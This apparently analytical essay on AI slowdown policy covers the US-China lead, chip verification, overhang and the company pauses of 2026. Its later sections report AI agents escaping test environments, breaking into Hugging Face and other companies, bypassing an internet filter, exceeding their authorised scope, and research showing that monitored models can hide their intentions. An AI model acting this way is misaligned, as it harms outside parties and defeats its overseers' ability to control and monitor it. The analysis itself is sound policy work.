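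### How far ahead the United States is

A leader in this model can be only as cautious as its lead allows, and the same is roughly true of a country that slows down alone. "Burning the lead", as the leading company does in Plan C, works only until the nearest rival catches up. So the size of the American lead over China largely determines how long the United States could slow down alone.

MIRI estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the raw American lead at four to eight months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a digest of news and reactions, reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. A single American company could therefore slow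 down for much less time than the whole country could before losing its lead.

The most detailed estimate comes from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026). It starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch counts from public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before that, so the essay estimates that the true gap is about two months longer.

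The gap is so small partly because Chinese developers learn from American ones. IFP estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese companies, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. That figure is plausible, since effective compute grows twelve- to fifteenfold a year, so a sixteenfold advantage amounts to 12 to 13 months of growth. IFP attributes about 6.5 months of the difference between this expected lead and the actual one to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The evidence for that estimate is scarce, and includes distillation experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

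A ChinaTalk essay prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Besides distilling, trailing companies can buy training data more cheaply a few months later, read about techniques that others have already tested, or benefit from stolen secrets. Without any of this, the essay estimates, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

### Burning the lead slowly or quickly

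The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, although the American lead is only four to eight months. This implies that Chinese developers would move at a third to two thirds of their normal speed without new American work to learn from.

A little algebra shows what that means for a partial slowdown. Let L be the lead in months, u the American speed as a fraction of normal, and a the fraction of its normal speed that China would keep if America stood still. If the help China gets from America shrinks in proportion to American progress, China's speed is $a + (1-a)u$. It closes the gap at a rate of $a(1-u)$, so the lead lasts

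$$\frac{L}{a(1-u)} \text{ months}$$

Over that time, America falls behind its normal schedule by $1-u$ months every month, which gives a total delay of $L/a$ that does not depend on the American speed, $u$.

With a six-month lead and a at one half, a complete halt uses up the lead in 12 months. Running at half speed makes the lead last 24 months but delays American progress by the same 12 months. This agrees with the AI Futures Project's judgement that slowing at home "can buy at most a year or so". If Chinese speed did not depend on America, a would be 1 and the delay would equal the lead, as it does for Halden.

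Assuming that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones thus doubles the estimated delay in this example. The best support for this assumption concerns coding. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges that Chinese companies had used to extract its models' abilities, and that roughly 13 million of them came from a MiniMax campaign focused on coding agents. A later Alibaba campaign, with 151 million exchanges, also targeted software engineering. Chinese developers therefore seem to depend on American models for coding, the skill that most directly speeds up AI research and so matters most for takeoff.

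But American companies are trying to end this dependence. According to the same essay, Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data others harvest from its models by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects people to find ways around them. If the safeguards worked, an American slowdown would slow China less, but the lead would grow towards 13 months, so the total delay would still be about a year. The dispute over distillation may therefore matter less to the length of a domestic slowdown than it first appears.

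ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' compute, or on their use of AI for research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up much of its compute loses proportionally less ground. Even after a fivefold cut, American companies would have about three times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. ChinaTalk expects that a rule that only postpones public releases would preserve or even widen the lead, because China would have fewer recent models to copy. But such a rule would not slow capability progress inside American companies.

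### Is a domestic slowdown enough?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps that need not happen in strict order. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought calls in 2023 to slow down had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Today's models are far more useful for that work, and he argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He believed developers could gain this time without giving up the American lead.

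In his later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) is firmer about the limits, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He would stop if he changed his mind about safety. He wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. This follows from Anthropic's view, set out in two scenarios for 2028, that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute and should not squander it.

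Lifland answered a day after the second essay. He read Amodei as implying, without saying so explicitly, that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project believes this would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so China would probably have to slow down too. The group recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If the Chinese government seemed determined to race anyway, the group thinks American companies should restart and go as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government tried to slow China by other means.

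The disagreement is mostly about how long alignment will take. The American lead is just about long enough if alignment needs one good year of research on near-dangerous models, but no domestic policy can provide five years. The upper end of Amodei's "year or two" exceeds the year that the AI Futures Project thinks is available, so it would need either a longer lead or Chinese cooperation.

The AI Futures Project still supports a domestic slowdown without waiting for a treaty. In August 2026 the group argued that China might follow the American example because it also wants safe AI, and that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. It added that American companies cannot currently protect their models from a determined foreign state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could have it soon afterwards. Companies that slowed down while improving their security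 might end up with a larger lead at the capability level where a lead matters.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend preparing for both outcomes. They would extend the American lead, which would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations, and develop verification technology that governments could use even if they distrust each other.

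Each larger group of participants can slow down for longer, because the nearest outsider is further behind.

| Who slows down | Who could end it | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | The leading Chinese companies | 6 months (MIRI) to about a year (AI Futures Project) |
| The United States and China | The next closest country | A couple of years (MIRI) |
| Nearly every country | A hidden project, or a collapse of the agreement | Years, possibly decades (AI Futures Project, MIRI) |

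### Checking chips instead of promises

Under an international slowdown, each government has to be sure that known chips are used only as their owners declare and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips. Both checks are easier for AI than for many other technologies, because frontier training needs huge numbers of specialised chips that very few companies can make.

In Plan A, America and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Astral Codex Ten notes that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories make them, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in America and SMIC in China. The two governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors to check. They then trace existing chips through sales records. Most are easy to find because they sit in data centres that use as much electricity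 as a power plant produces. Finally, the governments move nearly all chips into licensed data centres, which both sides can inspect with monitoring equipment that would take one to two years to develop.

MIRI's draft agreement has stricter limits on training. It bans runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover models companies had already released in 2025. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement. Member countries would find chips through intelligence work, mandatory reporting, inspections and whistleblowers, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need physical access to tell whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.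 MIRI hopes that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of this.

A limit on training runs becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations three years from now would match one trained with 27 times as many today. MIRI's proposal would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, as governments already do with some research on nuclear and chemical weapons. Algorithmic research is harder to check than chip use because much of it needs few chips. Plan A addresses the same problem by requiring companies to publish their research.

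Three academics at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "hardwired pause" in Mint in October 2026, summarising a report they had written with others. Governments would stop production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories could still make chips that run an approved model quickly but are impractical for training, such as chips with one model's weights built into the circuits. As these became common, governments would retire the older chips. Chips with built-in weights already exist, but few customers want hardware that runs only one model when better models appear every few months. During a pause, the chips would not become outdated in this way.

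The Berkeley group relies on bottlenecks further up the supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Only a few countries refine rare earths, and high-purity quartz comes from a handful of places. The group thinks that controls at a few such points would do much to enforce the pause, and that it could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

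| Proposal | What it limits | Main check | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Capabilities, through a ceiling that rises over time | Inspectors in licensed data centres | Grows about 10,000-fold by 2040 |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and some research | Monitoring of all large groups of chips | Existing chips can still run approved uses |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier models | Control of factories and their suppliers | Shifts to chips that only run models |

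The hardwired pause would rely less on inspectors monitoring how people use chips, because the new chips could do little beyond what they were built to do. It would also leave the fewest training chips available for a renewed race if the agreement failed. But it would give governments less room to raise a ceiling gradually, and it would leave fewer chips for alignment researchers, who also need to train models. The Berkeley group suggests internationally governed research centres where scientists could use training chips for declared work.

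A domestic slowdown needs much less verification equipment than an international one. The AI Futures Project thinks that resident auditors, whistleblower protection and harsh penalties could be enough to enforce rules on American companies. A foreign government is harder to check because it physically controls its data centres and can interfere with its own supply chain. If governments agreed to an international pause without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. The group therefore wants work on verification hardware to start years before an agreement.

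### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. A government that cheated as much as possible would have the other 1.5 percent. The group calculates that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. In the scenario, the hidden Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide.

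The time would be shorter if better algorithms leaked to the hidden project, which is one reason Plan A holds back algorithms and lets compute grow. The group is not very confident in the calculation. Its follow-up post *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls the estimates a best guess and asks other researchers to improve them.

The scenario gives a hidden project a less than 10 percent chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China might sign, continue in secret and benefit even if the secret project got nowhere. This is a good reason not to assume that nobody would cheat, but it does not raise the chance that a hidden project would win. A government that cheats also slows down the 98.5 percent of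 its own chips that inspectors can see.

Another reader considered real-time monitoring of all compute by the American and Chinese governments at least as frightening as superintelligence. MIRI accepts that its proposed agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule, could leak sensitive information and would give up the American lead, but it considers these drawbacks smaller than the risks of racing.

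Even with good monitoring, officials must decide whether an unexplained gap in the records is an accounting mistake or the start of a secret project. A government that wants to keep the agreement has a reason to believe it was a mistake, while one that wants to leave has a reason to suspect cheating. The Berkeley group argues in Mint that governments are playing a repeated game, in which a country that cheats gains now but loses the benefits of later cooperation. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the race happens once and the winner takes everything. The repeated game is a reasonable model of a long pause at capabilities far below superintelligence. But once another year of secret work could give a country a decisive advantage, there may be no later rounds in which to punish it.

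Agreements also weaken over time. Astral Codex Ten points to the START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine strained them. New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on a university's hardware, and then no inspection system could find everyone doing it. For these reasons, Plan A aims to finish its alignment work within a decade or two, whereas MIRI's halt might last for decades. A longer halt depends more on restricting research, because the number of chips a violator needs keeps falling.

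### What happens when the limits end

During a pause, factories may continue to make chips and researchers may continue to have ideas. Whether this matters depends on how quickly developers could use the accumulated chips and ideas. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, contrasts two simplified models. In one, developers resume progress at the old rate after the pause, so a one-year pause delays progress by exactly a year. In the other, an underlying progress curve keeps rising during the pause, and developers jump back to it as soon as they are allowed to train again.

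The table shows both for a one-year pause that starts now. It gives capability in months of normal progress from today's level.

| Months from now | No pause | Old rate resumes | Jump back to the old curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 12, just before the pause ends | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 12, just after it ends | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 18 | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| 24 | 24 | 12 | 24 |

Suppose the critical window, the range of abilities just below the dangerous ones, runs from 6 to 12 on this scale. Without a pause, researchers would have six months to study models in that range. If progress resumes at the old rate, they still have six months, but a year later. If developers jump back to the old curve, AI passes through the whole window on the day the pause ends, so the pause gives researchers time to prepare but no time to study the most informative models. If developers recover half of the lost year,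 AI enters the window when the pause ends and leaves it six months later, so the pause delays the window by six months.

The two models also have opposite consequences for the lead. Suppose an American company is seven months ahead of a Chinese one and pauses alone for a year. If it resumes at its old rate, it ends up five months behind and stays there. If it jumps back to its old curve, it regains its seven-month lead on the day it restarts. Both results assume that the Chinese company's speed does not depend on the American company. Critics may fear a permanent loss of the lead or a leap forward after the pause, but the larger the leap, the smaller the permanent loss.

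AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between the models but doesn't say where. Much depends on what the pause covers. If it covers only large training runs, companies can still buy chips and look for better algorithms. They could then restart a year later with 12 to 15 times the effective compute, a normal year's growth, which puts them back on the old curve. If the pause also stops research on algorithms, only the chips accumulate, and they make up for about seven of the 12 lost months. If it stops the growth in chips as well, nothing accumulates and progress resumes at the old rate.

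Even after the most permissive pause, developers probably could not jump straight to where they would have been without it. They learn from each training run how to do a larger one. Better models bring in revenue, investment, staff and data, and help with research, and a company that pauses for a year misses a year of these benefits. However, if an AI could already do research during the pause, it would have far more chips to run on when the pause ended.

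A few kinds of evidence would help show which model is closer to the truth. One is how good a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. If it would have been almost as good as GPT-4, compute is what matters and developers can catch up quickly once they have the chips. If it would have been much worse, they also need the algorithms and experience of the years in between. Researchers can ask the same about a very large training run today compared with one of the same size a few years from now. It would also help to know what stops companies from increasing training compute much faster than they do. If the obstacle is money or chips, both can accumulate during a pause, but if it is engineering skill, a pause does not help. The best evidence would be a historical technology whose main input kept growing while a ban held back its use, but according to the essay there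 is probably no such case. Whitfill and colleagues found that more compute lengthens time horizons even when algorithms stay nearly the same, which suggests that extra chips alone would recover some of the lost progress.

An overhang does harm only if the limits end suddenly or someone evades them. Limits can end suddenly when a law expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a shock such as a foreign breakthrough. AI Impacts therefore advises governments to decide what will follow a ceiling before they impose it, and suggests raising it gradually. A domestic slowdown carries less of this risk because the United States can fall only about a year behind its normal schedule before China catches up, which limits the size of the overhang. An international slowdown can last long enough to build up a very large overhang.

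### Compute that both sides can destroy

Plan A deliberately lets the overhang grow, because it holds back algorithms instead of chips. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, calls the extra chips "dry tinder". If the agreement broke down, companies could switch them from serving customers to AI research, and Forethought expects the resulting race to be much faster and more dangerous than if Plan A had never happened.

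How much risk a failed plan adds depends on what would have happened without the plan. Forethought argues that if an ordinary race is already 99 percent likely to cause extinction, making it 100 times faster cannot add much risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion and the risk was 10 percent, the extra chips could cause an explosion that would not have happened otherwise. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, who both worked on *AI 2040*, disagree about this baseline. Kokotajlo considers an ordinary race far more dangerous than Greenblatt does, so a failed Plan A would add more risk by Greenblatt's estimates.

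To deter America and China from abandoning a slowdown agreement, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. Each country would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them. A country that left the agreement would lose the chips that would have made leaving worthwhile, so neither should want to leave. If the deterrent failed, destroying everything built since 2030 would still return compute to roughly its level before the agreement.

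The threat to destroy data centres has to be believable, and this becomes harder as the plan succeeds. By 2035 in the scenario, AI systems and robots do most of the work, so carrying out the threat would wreck both economies. This gives both governments a strong reason to keep the agreement, but it also gives each a reason to doubt that the other would respond to a small or ambiguous violation by destroying data centres. Destruction would also make hidden chips more valuable, since a secret stock that is negligible compared with the 2040 total could give its owner a real advantage once most of the visible chips were gone.

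No one can destroy an algorithm. Plan A limits the algorithmic part of the overhang by slowing research, but only if the restrictions work for the full ten years. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* describes an alternative that would mainly limit compute and let algorithms improve. It would leave fewer idle chips and would be easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect ideas. But the improved algorithms would be permanent and would help a hidden project as much as a declared one.

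## What the pauses and delays of 2026 show

The slowdowns in the previous sections are fictional, proposed or modelled. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their own frontier work several times, although no law required it. These pauses and delays show what can lead a company to slow down, how much it stops and how its rivals respond, but they were far too short to show whether a long slowdown would make AI safer. Several concern reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

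| Announced | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Unclear |
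| September 28 (press reports) | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

### OpenAI's two weeks in August

In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have "Critical" cybersecurity abilities. This is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities.

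OpenAI then paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor more of what its models did. It also held back its largest planned RL run but continued smaller training runs and evaluations so that staff could study how the models behaved.

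A separate restriction affected the use of finished models. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later restored a more limited way to run code and checked each workload before letting it restart. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure computers, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. The company said the new standards had caused significant costs and delays, so the two-week figure understates how much of its research was held up.

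*OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, noted that OpenAI gave no timetable for resuming the suspended Astra work. The largest run restarted on August 28, as OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The first customers received Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the company had identified the danger.

The monitoring continued after the pause ended. Automated classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to further automated checks. OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, so such an alarm can cause a small pause of its own. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. AFP noted as a weakness that OpenAI's own research in 2025 had found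 that a monitored model can learn to hide its intentions.

OpenAI made these decisions alone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". The Tribune printed his statement in *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Anthropic had also found break-ins of its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. The two close rivals restricted part of their training at about the same time without an agreement to do so.

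### The wider stop in September

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter meant to block internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" (inference means running a trained model) for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) gives this account, but the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Both incidents could have contributed.

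Of the real decisions, this one is closest to what the worried researchers in *AI 2027* ask for, which is an end to all internal use of the newest model. A model without tools can still answer questions, but it cannot run experiments or edit a company's code. If OpenAI applied its wording strictly, its best models stopped doing most of the work that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it set no date. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", but they gave no end date. The only estimate of its length comes from a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who guessed, without inside information, that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by around six weeks during the autumn.

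At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Like other limits on releases, this one probably affected OpenAI's revenue more than the pace of its capability development. The limits on tool use would have affected that pace directly.

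OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's pause, and Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei disclosed on November 30 that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The delay did not follow a particular incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. Anthropic will postpone the run again if it is not satisfied in January.

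Much of Anthropic's work continued, including small-scale research and development, which the Japanese outlet Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. It then paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

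Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens of technical employees also moved from RL, pretraining and inference teams to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, were following. Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

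The transfers may slow the company more than the postponement does. The AI Futures Project estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, but that estimate covers only the training run, not the loss of experienced researchers from capabilities work. One LessWrong commenter similarly called the announcement more than a delay because it included these other sacrifices.

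Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies to every new model that advances the frontier. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would change the company's work much more. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 48 days apart. If models that advance the frontier finish training at similar intervals, a 14-day wait leaves researchers one model behind less than a third of the time, while a 60-day wait would leave them at least one model behind all the time.

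Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leads between American companies are so short, but it looks smaller compared with how fast Anthropic is speeding up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If Anthropic stopped all research for six weeks of a year and worked at the doubled speed for the other 46, it would still make as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed.

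Anthropic had already accepted a longer delay of a different kind, in releasing a model. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Anthropic's researchers could in principle have used the model during that time.

### Can outsiders check a pause?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. One LessWrong commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would now use its compute for their later training stages, as it would have done anyway. In that case the company would give up almost nothing by delaying.

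The best evidence of a delay is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public. It already stated that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company rescheduled something. Another commenter argued that if the pause were fake, a whistleblower would probably come forward. These arguments support the claim that a training run started late, but they cannot show how much Anthropic's research slowed.

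Anthropic's share price is also weak evidence of how large the delay was. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious loss. But investors had been able to read about the delay for five weeks by then, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a major index.

Amodei proposes to solve the problem of checking by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed shows that such evaluators can measure something close to the pace of capability progress, which outsiders need to judge a slowdown. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers the commitments excellent but concludes that neither company has fully delivered employee-like access, partly because companies want to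 protect their intellectual property.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies could avoid pausing under their own written policies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more dangerous models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

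The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a similar exception. It allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and then announce the adjustment publicly.

Both clauses follow the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities can take only as much care as its lead allows. Later in 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed the offer in June as a pledge that "never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

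Neither the November delay nor OpenAI's pauses depended on what rivals did, so both companies did more than their policies required. A likely reason is that a delay of a few weeks would not use up a lead of a few months. The policies' clauses about rivals would matter most if a company needed to stop for longer than its lead, and nothing in 2026 tested that.

Similar evidence also led companies to different decisions. KTVU lists incidents involving OpenAI's agents and three other companies' models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta's Muse model got into another company's systems during a security test. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, which Google disclosed in September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Meta postponed a Muse release over safety and security, but its chief executive, Mark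 Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

Google kept releasing models while Anthropic's pretraining was on hold. Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and November 18, though it is a partisan site and its count is weak evidence. Google said that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. The releases suggest that Anthropic's example did not lead Google to hold back its products. They do not show that Google sped up to exploit the delay, since it had probably trained these models before Anthropic disclosed anything. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, the development that worried Amodei most.

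### The limits that company leaders proposed

The same incidents led to public calls to slow down. After the break-ins, more than 1,000 tech employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which urged the American government to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI.

Amodei took up the phrase in September and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every frontier company to behave as if the incident had happened to it, but he said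 pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

His November essay turned this into five principles for a law covering only frontier companies. The companies would assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, and again before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also require the longer waiting period. Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

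The second and fifth principles would move part of the decision about pace from companies to the state. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that the essay proposes no values for the thresholds. The essay leaves them to a qualified agency, and until someone sets them, nobody can say which model would trigger a stop. Diario TI also notes that Amodei presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

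Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, replied that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but had not discussed aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expected large companies to shape rules that only they could afford to follow. thezvi worried instead that the tests and audits would be too weak. He noted that Anthropic had written one safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping a separate policy that it actually used. He also wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined. Among Amodei's stated objections, the fear that authoritarian states will get ahead is a reason not to pause alone, whereas the benefits of AI and confidence in building it safely would count against even a pause that everyone observed.

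Altman and Brockman published their proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want to limit how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody understood it. Society could raise the limits as safety measures improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

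OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, together with other evaluations. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company will publish its own perplexity results over time, although they are commercially sensitive. OpenAI believes the test for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the model, since more capable models have become harder to monitor. Because perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, a limit that relied on it alone could miss abilities that a model gains through RL, the stage OpenAI paused in August.

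The limit Altman and Brockman describe resembles the rising ceiling in Plan A of *AI 2040*, although they give no figure. It would allow superintelligence, as long as it did not get too far ahead of people. Altman expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress in the short run, so the harder question of how much smarter than people AI should become can wait a little.

### What governments did

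In late September President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. He took two steps that do not affect the speed of development.

On September 29 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The main commitments concern internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and none of these commitments limits how fast a company may go. They could still make a later limit easier to enforce, because an auditor already inside the company could check compliance. Amodei regards the accord as support for the embedded evaluators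 he had proposed.

The other step followed Trump's meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping. On September 25, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China calls the latter simply an AI dialogue. It could be a starting point for the negotiations in Plan A, but neither country has agreed to slow down.

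A change in Congress could bring tighter rules. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, expects power in Washington to shift soon and notes growing calls for new restrictions. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would let a single state impose a stricter limit on the pace of AI development than Congress does.

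### How the real decisions differ from the vote in AI 2027

| | *AI 2027* | Second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A committee of executives and officials | Company leaders |
| What prompted it | Circumstantial signs of misalignment and a leaked memo | Break-ins, a capability warning, or a higher internal standard |
| What stopped | Use of the best model | Some training runs, some uses of models, some releases |
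| How often | One vote, then a later choice by the president | Seven measures in under four months |
| Length | A few months | Two weeks to at least six, where known |

The fictional vote slows research much more, leaving OpenBrain with less than a third of its research speed. A real company that stopped all research for two weeks in every eight would keep three quarters of its speed, and none of the pauses of 2026 stopped all research. A scenario writer who wanted to follow the real pattern would replace the single vote with a rule that a company applies repeatedly. Under this rule, an incident or a test result would stop some of the work until the company judged its safeguards good enough. The story would then depend on how often the rule applied and on who judged the safeguards.

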